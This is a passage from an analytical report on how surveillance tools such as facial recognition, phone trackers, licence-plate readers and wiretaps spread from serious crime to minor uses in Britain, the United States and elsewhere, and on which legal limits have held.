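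Police can also request searches of passport photographs, which people supply to travel. Wilding and Hymas revealed in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* that forces had made hundreds of these searches without public knowledge. In October 2023, the policing minister, Chris Philp, announced plans to use passport photographs to identify suspects in all burglaries, thefts and shoplifting, which would have extended the searches to much less serious crimes. But in December 2025, the Home Office's published policy still limited them to serious crime, national security and the protection of life. Home Office staff run the searches and must be satisfied that police have exhausted less intrusive methods, which may help to explain why Liberty Investigates counted only a little over a thousand in two years.

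### From ceremonies to high streets

Police began using live facial recognition at big public events. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police used it at a football final in Cardiff the next year. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) cites an early deployment by the Met at the Remembrance Sunday service at the Cenotaph in November 2017. Police were looking there for people with an obsessive interest in public figures, whether or not they were wanted for a crime. Live recognition was therefore never purely a tool for catching serious offenders.

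Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's facial recognition deployments with support from the rights group Liberty. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled them unlawful, partly because the force's policy left officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The court did not say which offences were serious enough to justify using the technology.

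The Met had announced regular operational use earlier that year, and said its watchlists would consist mainly of people wanted for serious and violent offences. The purposes it now lists on its *Live Facial Recognition* page cover most of what a police force does: preventing and detecting crime, finding wanted criminals, safeguarding vulnerable people and protecting people from harm.

Police scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The Home Office counted ten forces in England and Wales that had used live facial recognition by December 2025, though *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, from the technology trade body techUK, gives thirteen. The government has since spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and British Transport Police have extended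 their trial to London Underground stations.

It is harder to tell whether the offences have become less serious. The Met recorded 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, for offences that included rape, domestic abuse, knife crime and robbery. More than a quarter involved violence against women and girls. The consultation does not break down the rest, so we cannot tell how many arrests were for less serious offences, such as missing a court date.

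Watchlists show more clearly how the purpose has widened. Hundreds of children have been on them, according to Liberty's *Facial recognition consultation opportunity for safeguards* (2025). At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. The other 79 were apparently keeping to their conditions. Checking on known offenders is a serious purpose that many people would support, but it differs from finding someone who is wanted.

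### Six months in Croydon

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met ran live facial recognition in Croydon, south London, using cameras mounted on lampposts and other fixtures instead of vans. Staff switched the cameras on and monitored them remotely while officers waited in the street to make stops. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Those arrested included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault.

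The Met reported one false alert. At that rate, scanning 8.6 million faces a year would produce about 18 false alerts. At a rate of one in 1,000, the ceiling the Home Office set for a separate immigration trial, it would produce 8,600. The Met had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* examined the claim in June 2026.

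In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers also cite a 10.5% fall in overall crime in the area compared with the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls.

A before-and-after comparison like this can show that crime fell while the cameras were there, but not how far it would have fallen without them. Crime may have been falling across London. If the Met chose Croydon after an unusually bad year, some improvement was likely anyway. The officers waiting to make arrests may have deterred offenders even without the cameras, and some offenders may have moved to the next town centre. Croydon's figures, like Virginia's on car theft, need to be compared with the wider trend.

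The arrests are firmer evidence because police found 173 people, although they would have caught some of them eventually without the cameras. The Met planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. If it introduced them in some areas before others and published crime figures for both, the results would be much more informative than Croydon's.

### A custody search on a phone

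In November 2026, the Metropolitan Police gave 100 officers a handheld facial recognition app for a six-month trial (Privacy International, 2026). The app compares a photograph with about one million custody images. Officers must explain why they are taking the photograph but do not need the person's consent, according to *Facial recognition* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software.

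According to the Home Office, only the South Wales and Gwent forces were using handheld facial recognition a year earlier. Merseyside Police have since put it on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area. The force told Liberty Investigates, for *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, that officers use it "where a legitimate policing purpose exists" and only after exhausting other reasonable ways to identify someone. Almost anything an officer does on duty has a legitimate policing purpose, so the requirement to try other methods first is nearly the only limit on its use.

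The app benefits some of the people police stop, because an officer who doubts someone's name can check it in the street instead of taking the person into custody.

Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that the app lets officers identify people by pointing a camera at them, even though people in Britain do not generally have to identify themselves to police unless they have broken the law. The group also found that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of handheld scans in South Wales but only 7% of the population. Officers may have scanned them more readily than other people they had stopped, or stopped them more often to begin with. The comparison does not show which, and either would be a concern.

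The public seems warier of handheld facial recognition than of live or retrospective use. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, 11% said handheld use was never acceptable, compared with 8% for live recognition of crime suspects and 1% for retrospective searches.

### The immigration watchlist

The clearest British case of downward migration in facial recognition is in immigration enforcement, where the Home Office widened its watchlist twice in about a year.

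| Policy | Whom the cameras could look for | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | People under deportation orders | Time-limited trial at one port |
| Early 2026 | Also people wanted on warrant for immigration crimes | A specified port or ports |
| October 2026 | Also people in administrative cases, with no crime alleged | Reported plans for transport hubs and other public places |

The Home Office trialled live facial recognition at Holyhead, the Welsh port for ferries from Dublin. South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police supplied the staff and equipment, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025), so immigration officials did not have to build their own system. At first, the watchlist could include only people subject to a deportation order, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition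 adoption begins with PoC at ports*. Three days of scanning found no matches among 2,038 faces. Another three days, with 5,474 faces, produced two alerts and one arrest, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. The trial eventually led to three arrests in nine days.

The next version, the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, added people wanted on warrant for immigration-related crimes. The department published a further version on 8 October 2026 that covered administrative enforcement. According to the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), the policy's safeguards require officials to justify each deployment and restrict the watchlist, and prohibit enforcement action based on an automated alert alone.

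Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch made the usual complaint about function creep, arguing that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches is different in kind from looking for criminals. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, raised the more practical problem that official immigration records have contained errors. A wrong record can put someone with every right to be in the country on a watchlist, and accurate face matching does not correct that mistake.

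The plan's current status is unclear. On 4 November, press reports described cameras that would look for people who had overstayed their visas. Harkness (2026) reports in *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* that the relevant Home Office documents had disappeared from the government's website by the next day. Their removal makes the plan harder to examine, but doesn't show that it has been dropped.

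### Private watchlists

Shops use facial recognition to spot known or suspected thieves, and nightclubs use it to keep out people they have barred. These businesses can add people to their watchlists without a court or police officer deciding that they did anything wrong. These are among the least accountable uses in Britain because private businesses run them, often for minor matters, although data protection law still applies.

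Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops, is also introducing software that can send a person's photograph directly to police without that person knowing, according to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026). This could speed up the response to a violent thief, but it could also lead police to act on a shop's suspicion before anyone independent has checked it. Page argues in *Two cameras, two rules* that police and private users should have to meet consistent standards in public spaces.

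### The proposals of 4 November 2026

British police use live facial recognition under a mix of common law, data protection law, human rights law and police guidance. The government intends to replace this with a dedicated framework in its Police Reform Bill. A new watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing regulators. It would advise on standards, check compliance and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have a separate one.

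The bill would also require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office takes this to mean that police may use the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. This would rule out scanning a crowd without a particular reason to expect a wanted person there. But the test becomes easier to pass as a force adds names to its watchlist, and a force with thousands of names would almost always pass it on a busy London shopping street. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to the sex offenders at the carnival, a use the Home Office praised in the same announcement.

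The announcement sets no minimum level of seriousness for using facial recognition. The 2025 consultation had asked whether the seriousness of the harm should help decide when police can use the technology, and suggested that less serious cases might need stronger justification and more senior approval. Two weeks after the government responded, William Webster, who oversees police use of the technology as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still asking how the government would measure necessity and proportionality (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). He would have had little reason to ask if it had already set a minimum offence or sentence. The bill or the code could still add one.

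The framework's scope has widened since the consultation, which proposed to cover only law enforcement work. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends it to "other public bodies", and EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that it would include certain safeguarding work. Webster welcomed this. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the rules to bind councils, the tax authority and the benefits department, so it will presumably welcome the change too.

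However, the framework would give authorised bodies "specific powers" as well as obligations, as RIPA did for councils. Wider coverage could restrain public bodies or empower them, depending on which ones the bill authorises and for what purposes.

Ministers and police chiefs argue mainly from results. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, says policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Supporters can also cite the Home Office survey, in which 89% of people accepted live recognition for murder and 76% for burglary, theft and robbery. A smaller majority, 56%, accepted it for antisocial behaviour, which is far less serious than the crimes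 ministers usually mention.

Another argument for a broad watchlist is that once a camera is scanning everyone on a street, adding burglars to a list of rapists makes little difference to the other passers-by. But a broad list also justifies putting cameras on many more streets.

Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) calls for a default ban on live facial recognition, with exceptions only for serious needs and with independent authorisation. National guidance currently lets a police superintendent, or an inspector in urgent cases, authorise a deployment, so nobody outside the force has to approve it. Big Brother Watch wants police to halt new deployments until Parliament has passed a law. Webster supports the government's direction but considers live recognition intrusive, and has seen forces use it in different ways.

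PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), from a university research project, argues that any closed list of permitted uses would need revising soon after it became law, and favours general tests such as necessity and proportionality. EU law, by contrast, lists permitted purposes. The Home Office also rejected a list for council surveillance, but it chose a six-month sentence threshold instead. A similar threshold would be possible for police facial recognition. Without one, the meaning of "proportionate" will depend on the code, the watchdog and eventually the courts.

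### American immigration agents' apps

In the United States, immigration agents have used handheld facial recognition on the street with much weaker safeguards. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, was using an app called Mobile Fortify. It lets agents check pedestrians with a tool previously used on passengers at the border. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, including those that border officers take of travellers.

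US immigration agents have used facial recognition on citizens. A 2025 video shows them stopping a teenager who said he was American but had no identification, then photographing his face. According to an internal government document obtained by 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told the committee that agents could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. The UK Home Office's written policy, by contrast, forbids enforcement based only on an alert.

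Local police received a separate, more limited app. In November 2025, Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency of Border Patrol, put Mobile Identify on Google's app store for state and local officers working under "287(g)" agreements, which let them do some immigration work with ICE training and supervision. 404 Media reported that the app did not show officers a name. Instead, they saw an instruction either to contact ICE with a reference number or not to detain the person.

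The terms therefore restricted who could use the app and how much they learned, but did not limit its use to serious cases, since immigration status is often a civil matter. The app disappeared from the store within about a month. That stopped new downloads there, but officers who had already installed it may have kept access.

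## Why do uses widen, and how often does it happen?

The Home Office widened its immigration watchlist by rewriting a policy. Buford's school police needed no new rule, because their existing camera network could help show where a pupil lived. Five mechanisms account for much of this spread: falling cost per use, outside money, vendors' need for customers, data sharing by default, and gradual legal change. The evidence on how often uses widen is much weaker than the evidence for these mechanisms.

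### The price of one more search

Howard County, Maryland, spent at least $452,000 on its phone-tracking system and used it at least 129 times from 2011 to 2016, according to Capital News Service. That is about $3,500 a use. For a total cost C and n uses, the average cost is C/n, and one more use lowers it by C/(n(n + 1)).

| Number of uses | Average cost per use | Fall in the average from one more use |
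|---|---|---|
| 1 | $452,000 | $226,000 |
| 10 | $45,200 | $4,109 |
| 50 | $9,040 | $177 |
| 129 | $3,504 | $27 |
| 500 | $904 | $2 |

Anyone who has to defend the purchase of a cell-site simulator has a reason to care about its average cost per use. An officer deciding whether to use it tonight faces a much lower cost, mostly for staff time. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put the running cost at $105 an hour, with two federal agents at $50 each and the car at $5. At that rate, a four-hour search costs $420.

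Before buying the machine, a police chief should ask whether the likely cases are worth about $3,900 each, the cost including equipment and staff. Once the county has bought it, the equipment money is spent whether or not the machine is used, so it is worth using on any case worth more than the $420 it adds in costs. Murders and kidnappings may justify the purchase, but a suburban county has few of them, and the machine would otherwise sit idle. Less serious cases fill that time, and each one makes the purchase look like better value.

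Howard County's drug searches made the system look almost a third cheaper per use, which was misleading because they barely changed the cost per arrest. They made up 41 of the 129 uses and led to one arrest. Without them, the average use would have cost about $5,100, and the cost per arrest would have been about $17,400 instead of $16,700. Not all the drug searches were meant to lead to an immediate arrest, and the log doesn't record why officers chose these cases, so the figures are consistent with the cost explanation but don't prove it.

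An agency can also lend out equipment that would otherwise sit idle. Maryland's state police made their simulator available to other forces in the state, according to testimony reported by The Washington Times, so those forces could use it without buying their own.

### When staff time runs out as a limit

In 2012, the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Jones* that police had carried out a search by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and using it to monitor the car's movements for 28 days. Justice Alito observed that before computers, only an unusually important investigation would have justified the expense of watching someone for so long. The high cost had limited long surveillance to serious cases without the need for legislation.

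Bankston and Soltani calculated how far that cost had fallen.

| Method of following one person | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $275 | $184,800 |
| Cell-site simulator in one car | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS tracker on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company (Sprint's 2009 price) | $0.04 | $30 |

The GPS figure covers four hours of agents' time to fit and remove the tracker, plus a $40 monthly fee. GPS tracking is 770 times cheaper than the five cars because nobody has to stay on duty. Bankston and Soltani suggest, as a rule of thumb, that courts should treat the use of a new technique as a search under the Fourth Amendment if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. The cell-site simulator would not meet that test when compared with five cars, but it still spread to minor cases, so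 a tool evidently doesn't have to be almost free to spread in this way.

Their estimates leave out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. For a GPS tracker, the review could easily cost more than the tracking. An agent who spent one eight-hour day studying a month of someone's movements would add $400 to the $240. Software that did the same work for a few dollars would remove most of the remaining cost.

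Tests on a different kind of investigation suggest that AI can already do this sort of work cheaply. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the online profiles of known people, then had AI agents search the web to identify the people. The agents could do the whole task, which had previously needed a lot of manual work, for $1 to $4 per profile. At $50 an hour, $4 buys less than five minutes of a federal agent's time. Howard County's $452,000 would pay for at least 113,000 such attempts.

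*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports that an AI agent compiled more accurate and detailed profiles of people than human experts did, for about the price of a cup of coffee. The agent's best version also identified people's photographs 83% of the time, while the other AI systems tested never did. Neither experiment used police data, but much of an analyst's work with plate sightings or phone records also consists of searching scattered data for a person's identity and habits.

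A police force that pays $4 per profile is under less pressure to find extra uses for the tool than one that has to justify buying an expensive machine. But $4 is too little to deter trivial searches. Staff will still have to check the results, make stops and defend cases in court, so AI may increase the number of people police look at much faster than the number they arrest.

The Maryland State Police used their simulator, which needs a crew, 27 times in 2024. Licence plate readers need no one at the roadside, and the state's database held more than a billion of their readings, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center (2025). Baltimore's police alone contributed 272 million in 2024. A reading is much less than a search, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the number of readings depends on traffic and cameras and hardly at all on staff.

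### Outside money and free trials

A police department can get a tool without asking its council for funds when a grant, donor or supplier covers the initial cost, as Palantir did in New Orleans. The council first considers the tool when the bill arrives, and by then refusing means taking it away from officers who have come to rely on it.

EFF's *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes at a High and Dangerous Cost* (2026) describes police surveillance funded by grants and donors or provided free by companies. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a Flock camera system, which then cost the city about $39,000 a year. In Fall River, Massachusetts, the police decided not to pay $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system that gave frequent false alarms, but kept using it when the company offered it free. In San Francisco, the billionaire Chris Larsen gave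 $9.4 million for a police centre that combines data from many surveillance tools. He also backed a successful ballot measure that lets police use new surveillance technology for a year without oversight.

Similarly, federal counter-terrorism grants have paid for equipment used in everyday policing. *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (Crump, 2021) describes how Oakland, California, created a centre that linked all its surveillance systems after a two-minute council review. When residents found out, they protested and filled council meetings, and the city cut most of the project, although it had already spent millions of federal dollars.

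Oakland's reversal shows that outside money does not make a tool permanent. In Denver, though, the council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's Flock contract in May 2025, but the mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them. EFF campaigns against these tools and picked its examples to make a case, so they show how grants can lead to wider use but not how often they do.

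### Vendors need more customers

A company that has sold to the largest police forces can keep growing by finding smaller customers or by adding features for existing ones. Smaller customers see fewer serious crimes, and new features bring new uses, so a product can spread to trivial surveillance even if nobody at the company favours it.

Vendors also help customers find funding. Flock and Lexipol, a company that writes police policies, run a programme that identifies grants for plate readers and helps departments tailor their applications. Motorola Solutions advertises the homeland security grants that can pay for its video systems. Denver police have been testing drones from two suppliers, including Flock, and drones can carry plate readers into places that fixed cameras can't cover.

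Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) describes how a policy can create political support for its own expansion. A legislature might legalise marijuana but ban advertisements for it. The newly legal companies could then use their money, employees and sympathetic legislators to fight the ban. A new government programme similarly creates staff and beneficiaries who want it to grow. By this reasoning, the vendor of a camera network and the officers who use it become a lobby for expanding it.

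But commercial interests can also discourage wider use, as Palantir's worry about bad publicity did in New Orleans. Such restraint may last only while the vendor has more bargaining power than its customers.

### Data sharing by default

Data can reach new users without anyone buying a tool or voting on a new purpose. One organisation collects and stores data for its own reasons. A default setting, a broad sharing agreement or an existing legal power gives others access, and they use the data for their own purposes. The people who supplied it may have agreed only to the first use.

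Australia's pandemic records are one example. The federal government promised that police would not use data from COVIDSafe, its contact-tracing app. But the states ran the QR code check-ins that became mandatory in many places, and not all of them gave the same protection. Crikey (2021) reported that Queensland police admitted using a search warrant to get check-in data after a police pistol was stolen. The theft was serious and the officers had a warrant, so this was not an obvious abuse, but people scanning a code at a café had little reason to expect it.

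In the United States, federal grants support about 80 "fusion centres", which pool data from federal, state and local agencies. EFF cites a report that immigration agents used one near Philadelphia to search the city's licence plate reader network for undocumented drivers, although Philadelphia calls itself a sanctuary city. Even if a city limits what its own police do, it can lose control of its data once that data enters a shared system.

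### Small steps in the law

Volokh defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. People can see a clear difference between the two decisions and still choose the second, so a slippery slope doesn't require a failure of logic.

In one of Volokh's examples, which uses invented numbers, some voters want no street cameras, others want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and the rest want cameras with both. In each of the two groups that like cameras, 30% think buying them would cost too much.

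| Preferred policy | Support if cost were no object | Support when the city must buy cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 14% |
| Cameras with face recognition and an archive | 60% | 42% |

Suppose a change needs 55% of the vote. A proposal for the full system fails with 42%. A proposal for plain cameras then passes with 56%, because the 14% who want only cameras join the 42% who voted for the full system. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition to the existing cameras at no extra cost. This passes with 60%, because the 18% who liked the full system but objected to the price now support it. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but by voting for the cameras, the 14% helped bring about the result they most disliked.

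This example applies Howard County's arithmetic to voting. Once the public has paid for the equipment, a further use is easier to justify. The example probably exaggerates the effect because real upgrades are rarely free, but the cheaper the upgrade, the smaller the exaggeration.

Volokh describes other routes too. Voters and legislators have limited time, so they ignore small changes or defer to experts, and journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. Opponents may let a small change pass so as not to look extreme. People may also treat existing law as evidence of what is acceptable, which makes the next proposal seem more normal.

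Sweden went through a similar sequence, which the legal scholar Naarttijärvi traces in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In the early 1970s, parliament allowed preventive surveillance, including phone tapping, of foreigners whom Sweden considered members of terrorist organisations but could not deport. This surveillance usually applied to no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s, after the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme, two official inquiries refused to extend such powers, and one called further exceptions "out of the question".

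That limit lasted until after the 11 September attacks. In 2007, the security service got wider powers of preventive surveillance, and the government cited the old law on foreigners as proof that such powers were not new. In 2012, law enforcement agencies gained access to past phone records, including locations, to prevent or detect crimes that could carry two years in prison. The agencies could approve their own requests.

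The essay distinguishes this expansion from what it calls safeguard rollbacks, in which the purpose barely changes but the protections weaken. The 2007 law, for example, required particular reasons to believe that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found this requirement hard to meet, because evidence that strong would usually justify an ordinary criminal investigation. In 2015, parliament replaced the test with one based on risk and set a lower threshold for people linked to a dangerous organisation.

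Something similar happened with signals intelligence, the interception of electronic communications. When Sweden's defence agency began tapping cables in 2008, the government kept the police from directing its work. From 2013, the national police and the security service could direct that work but could not receive intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. The government dropped this limit in 2019 because it could have cut off reports about a terrorist plot just as suspicions became strong enough to open a case. The government instead barred both the police and the security service from using the information in criminal investigations.

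Rolling back a safeguard counts as downward migration if the same officials end up with less supervision, even though a list of users and purposes would show no change. A strict safeguard can also lead to its own rollback, because it keeps the number of uses low, which makes the power look ineffective, and reviewers then blame the safeguard. Reviewers are sometimes right, as the 2019 change suggests. Swedish law has also added supervision. In 2019, after a ruling by the EU's top court, prosecutors began approving requests for phone records, which the agencies making them had previously approved themselves.

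### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

These mechanisms make widening plausible, and it has happened with tools ranging from phone trackers to facial recognition. These examples do not show that it usually happens, because the best-known cases became known for being striking. Newspapers are more likely to report that police used a phone tracker in a case about chicken wings than that a force spent ten years using one only to find kidnappers. Koops notes that hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep" to criticise something, so the literature consists largely of complaints.

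Selective reporting can make spread seem much more common than it is. In an invented example, governments approve 1,000 tools, and 100 of them spread to minor uses. Reporters cover about half of those 100 and about one in a hundred of the other 900. Readers therefore hear about 59 tools, 50 of which spread. They could reasonably conclude that about 85% of tools spread, when the true figure is 10%.

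Secrecy causes an error in the opposite direction. Baltimore police used their cell-site simulator thousands of times before the public found out, and a licence-plate search marked "investigation" could be about anything. Some widening is therefore never counted, and nobody knows which error is larger.

A rate also needs a denominator, and most published records lack a useful one. Maryland's yearly simulator counts did not have to include the offences, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2020), so the state police total of 27 could consist entirely of murder cases or entirely of theft cases. It is also unclear what should count as one use. Baltimore reported 420 tracking attempts but only 44 incidents for the last eight months of 2020, according to The Baltimore Banner, so its use looks nearly ten times greater when measured by attempts.

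Trends also differ between forces. Howard County used its simulator 54 times in 2021, about double its earlier yearly average, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Howard County Police Department*. The state police were using theirs less over that time. Neither trend shows whether the cases became more or less serious.

Covid apps come closer to a fair sample, because many governments launched the same kind of tool at about the same time. *Lessons from the App Store* (Mevsimler, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports in 34 countries. Police used contact-tracing data in Singapore and Germany, companies in the United States sold such data, and India turned its app into a health data system. That is four countries out of 34, or about 12%, but the report gives these as examples and does not try to count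 every reuse, so 12% is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Many of the apps were also used only briefly, which left less time for new uses than a police force has with a camera network. Italy's decree, for instance, required the government to switch off its system by the end of 2020.

### A study that could settle it

Volokh wanted to illustrate slippery slopes with real histories but gave up because it is hard to tell whether a first step caused a later one or both would have happened anyway. He suggested also studying cases in which a first step seemed likely to lead to later ones but didn't. A better study would choose its cases before anyone knew how they turned out.

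Researchers could use contracts, grant awards and legislation to list every surveillance tool that a group of cities and national agencies approved in, say, 2015. They would need to search separately for gifts and free trials, which often bypass those records. For each tool, they would record the original users, purposes, approval rules and safeguards, and define in advance what would count as a minor use. They would then follow all the tools for ten years, including any that agencies abandoned. Starting with old approvals would avoid a ten-year wait, provided the records survived.

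Each year, researchers would draw a random sample of uses and compare the officer's stated reason with the case file, because the reasons in search logs are often vague and sometimes false. They would record lawful widening, breaches and personal abuse separately, and count tools whose use narrowed or moved towards more serious crime. The main result would be the share of tools that had moved downward after one, five and ten years. With 200 tools, a finding of 30% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, precise enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one.

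The same data could help test the mechanisms. If outside money matters, agencies that narrowly won a grant should later show more minor uses per officer than similar agencies that narrowly missed one. If cost matters, minor uses should rise after a price cut. Getting access to the data would be the hardest part, because the most secretive agencies would be the least likely to open their files and may also have the most to hide.

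Until someone does this work, we can only guess that tools usually spread to minor uses. There is good support for the weaker claim that they often can when using them takes little money or effort and nobody checks why they are used.

### When wider use is right

Most crime victims are victims of ordinary crime, not terrorism. In February 2013, someone robbed a 77-year-old Baltimore woman of her phone and other belongings at gunpoint. Police traced the phone with a cell-site simulator and, the next day, stopped a man with it as he got off a bus, Capital News Service reported. A defence lawyer objected that the device was "supposed to be used for terrorism". It is hard to see why the woman should have had less help because her robber had no political aims. Howard County's police also used their simulator in suicide cases and kidnappings.

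Singapore's government made a similar argument when it proposed giving police access to contact-tracing data for seven categories of serious crime, including murder and rape. Vivian Balakrishnan, a minister, said it was unreasonable to deny police some data when lives were at stake, according to Fortune (2021).

This argument is strong for using a tool against robbery but weak for using it against loud music, because the benefit is smaller and the intrusion is the same: a simulator collects bystanders' phone numbers whatever the offence. Helping victims also doesn't require less supervision. Openness might have served the victim better in the Baltimore robbery, where police secrecy about the simulator kept the phone out of evidence. The jury then deadlocked 11 to one, and the defendant pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in return for time already served.

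Supporters of wider use can also argue that it is democratic. Denmark's parliament voted to put burglars in the DNA database, and an elected body is entitled to decide that burglary matters more than it used to. Calling every such vote "creep" treats the original purposes as fixed, even though an elected body chose those too.

How much authority a decision has depends on how it was made. A two-minute review in Oakland has much less authority than a debated law, and in Denver the cameras stayed in place after a unanimous vote against them. Crump proposes requiring elected representatives to approve federally funded surveillance tools in public, with a written policy on their use. Even a careful local vote may not be enough when the tool reaches into other jurisdictions. Some of Buford's residency searches covered thousands of camera networks, and drivers in other places had no vote in Buford.

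Restrictions can also remain after the reasons for them have gone. *Assessing the Governance of Digital Contact Tracing in Response to COVID-19* (Hutler, Blasimme and colleagues, 2023) compared the rules in nine countries. It argues that places such as Switzerland and Italy protected privacy at the expense of public health, while others, such as South Korea and Ghana, collected far more data with too little transparency. The study compares laws and did not measure how many infections the stricter rules failed to prevent. It also notes that the apps worked best when many people used them, so privacy rules may have helped by making people more willing to take part.

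Someone who opposed a broad use may sensibly change their mind after seeing a narrow one work well. Volokh accepts this, but warns that some people would call the change desensitisation rather than learning. The backers of a programme often lead its evaluation, and its benefits are usually easier to see than its harms. A rescued child is easy to identify, for example, while the thousands of people whose data police searched may never know about the search. Volokh therefore advises people who fear the next step to negotiate for a sound evaluation while the first step is still under debate, when they have the most leverage.

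If people expect every narrow power to widen, they may reject one that would have done good and stayed narrow. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, and argues that firm limits can reduce it. For example, voters who trust that a ban on face recognition will last can support street cameras without worrying that face recognition will be added later.

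## Which legal limits on purpose have held?

A few legal limits on what a tool may be used for have lasted for decades. Legislators have loosened others, and police have found ways round several more. Whether a limit holds depends largely on what it restricts and on what happens when an official breaks it.

### The US wiretap list

American officials first tried to limit wiretapping through internal policy, with little success. Granick, Toomey and colleagues (2019), in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'*, write that the Department of Justice began letting its agents tap the phones of bootlegging syndicates in 1931. By that December, the attorney general had extended this to exceptional cases of other serious crime. In 1940, a later attorney general banned wiretapping by federal agents, but about two months later President Roosevelt allowed taps on suspected subversives. Federal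 wiretaps rose from six in 1940 to 517 in 1944.

From the late 1930s, federal courts refused to admit evidence from federal wiretaps. Agents still tapped phones for intelligence, because the Justice Department read the law as a ban on disclosing calls, not on listening to them. Federal prosecutors also used evidence from state police wiretaps until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1957. Excluding evidence deters police mainly when they need that evidence in court.

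Congress set firmer rules in the Wiretap Act of 1968, which it passed mainly to fight organised crime. To get a judge's order for a wiretap, investigators must show probable cause and explain why other methods have failed or probably would. They must also try not to record irrelevant conversations. The Act restricts wiretaps to a list of offences. In 1967, the Supreme Court had struck down a New York law that allowed them for any crime.

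The original list had 24 categories of offence, nearly all connected with national security or organised crime. Congress had amended it 31 times by 2018 and added two firearms offences in 2022. Not every amendment widened the list, and one in 2006 did little more than remove a semicolon. But the current version, in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, has 21 lettered paragraphs, one of which lists nearly 90 sections of the criminal code. Police can now seek a wiretap to investigate a false statement in a passport application, the theft of medical products or a failure to appear in court.

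The list does not apply to federal wiretaps on electronic communications such as emails and text messages. A judge can approve those wiretaps for any federal felony. The closed list, written for telephone calls, therefore restricted wiretapping less as people moved to other ways of communicating.

### What police use wiretaps for

Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. That is 58% fewer than the 4,148 authorised in 2015. Narcotics was the most serious offence in 51% of the 2025 applications, conspiracy in 7%, and homicide or assault in about 6%. About 32% fell into a catch-all category that includes other drug-related offences, so some applications may have involved minor offences.

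Drug cases have dominated wiretaps since the 1980s. Before that, gambling was the leading category, with 30% to 40% of wiretaps in both 1969 and 1977. Police were therefore using wiretaps for vice as well as violent crime almost from the start. Lengthening the list of crimes that qualify does not seem to have made passport offences or missed court dates a large share of wiretaps.

Cost and procedure probably explain this better than the list does. A federal agent who wanted to tap a phone over a false passport application would have to persuade a senior Justice Department official and then a judge. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, nearly 400 times Bankston and Soltani's estimate for a month of GPS tracking. The wiretap might also fail, since officials could not read the encrypted messages in 486 of that year's wiretaps.

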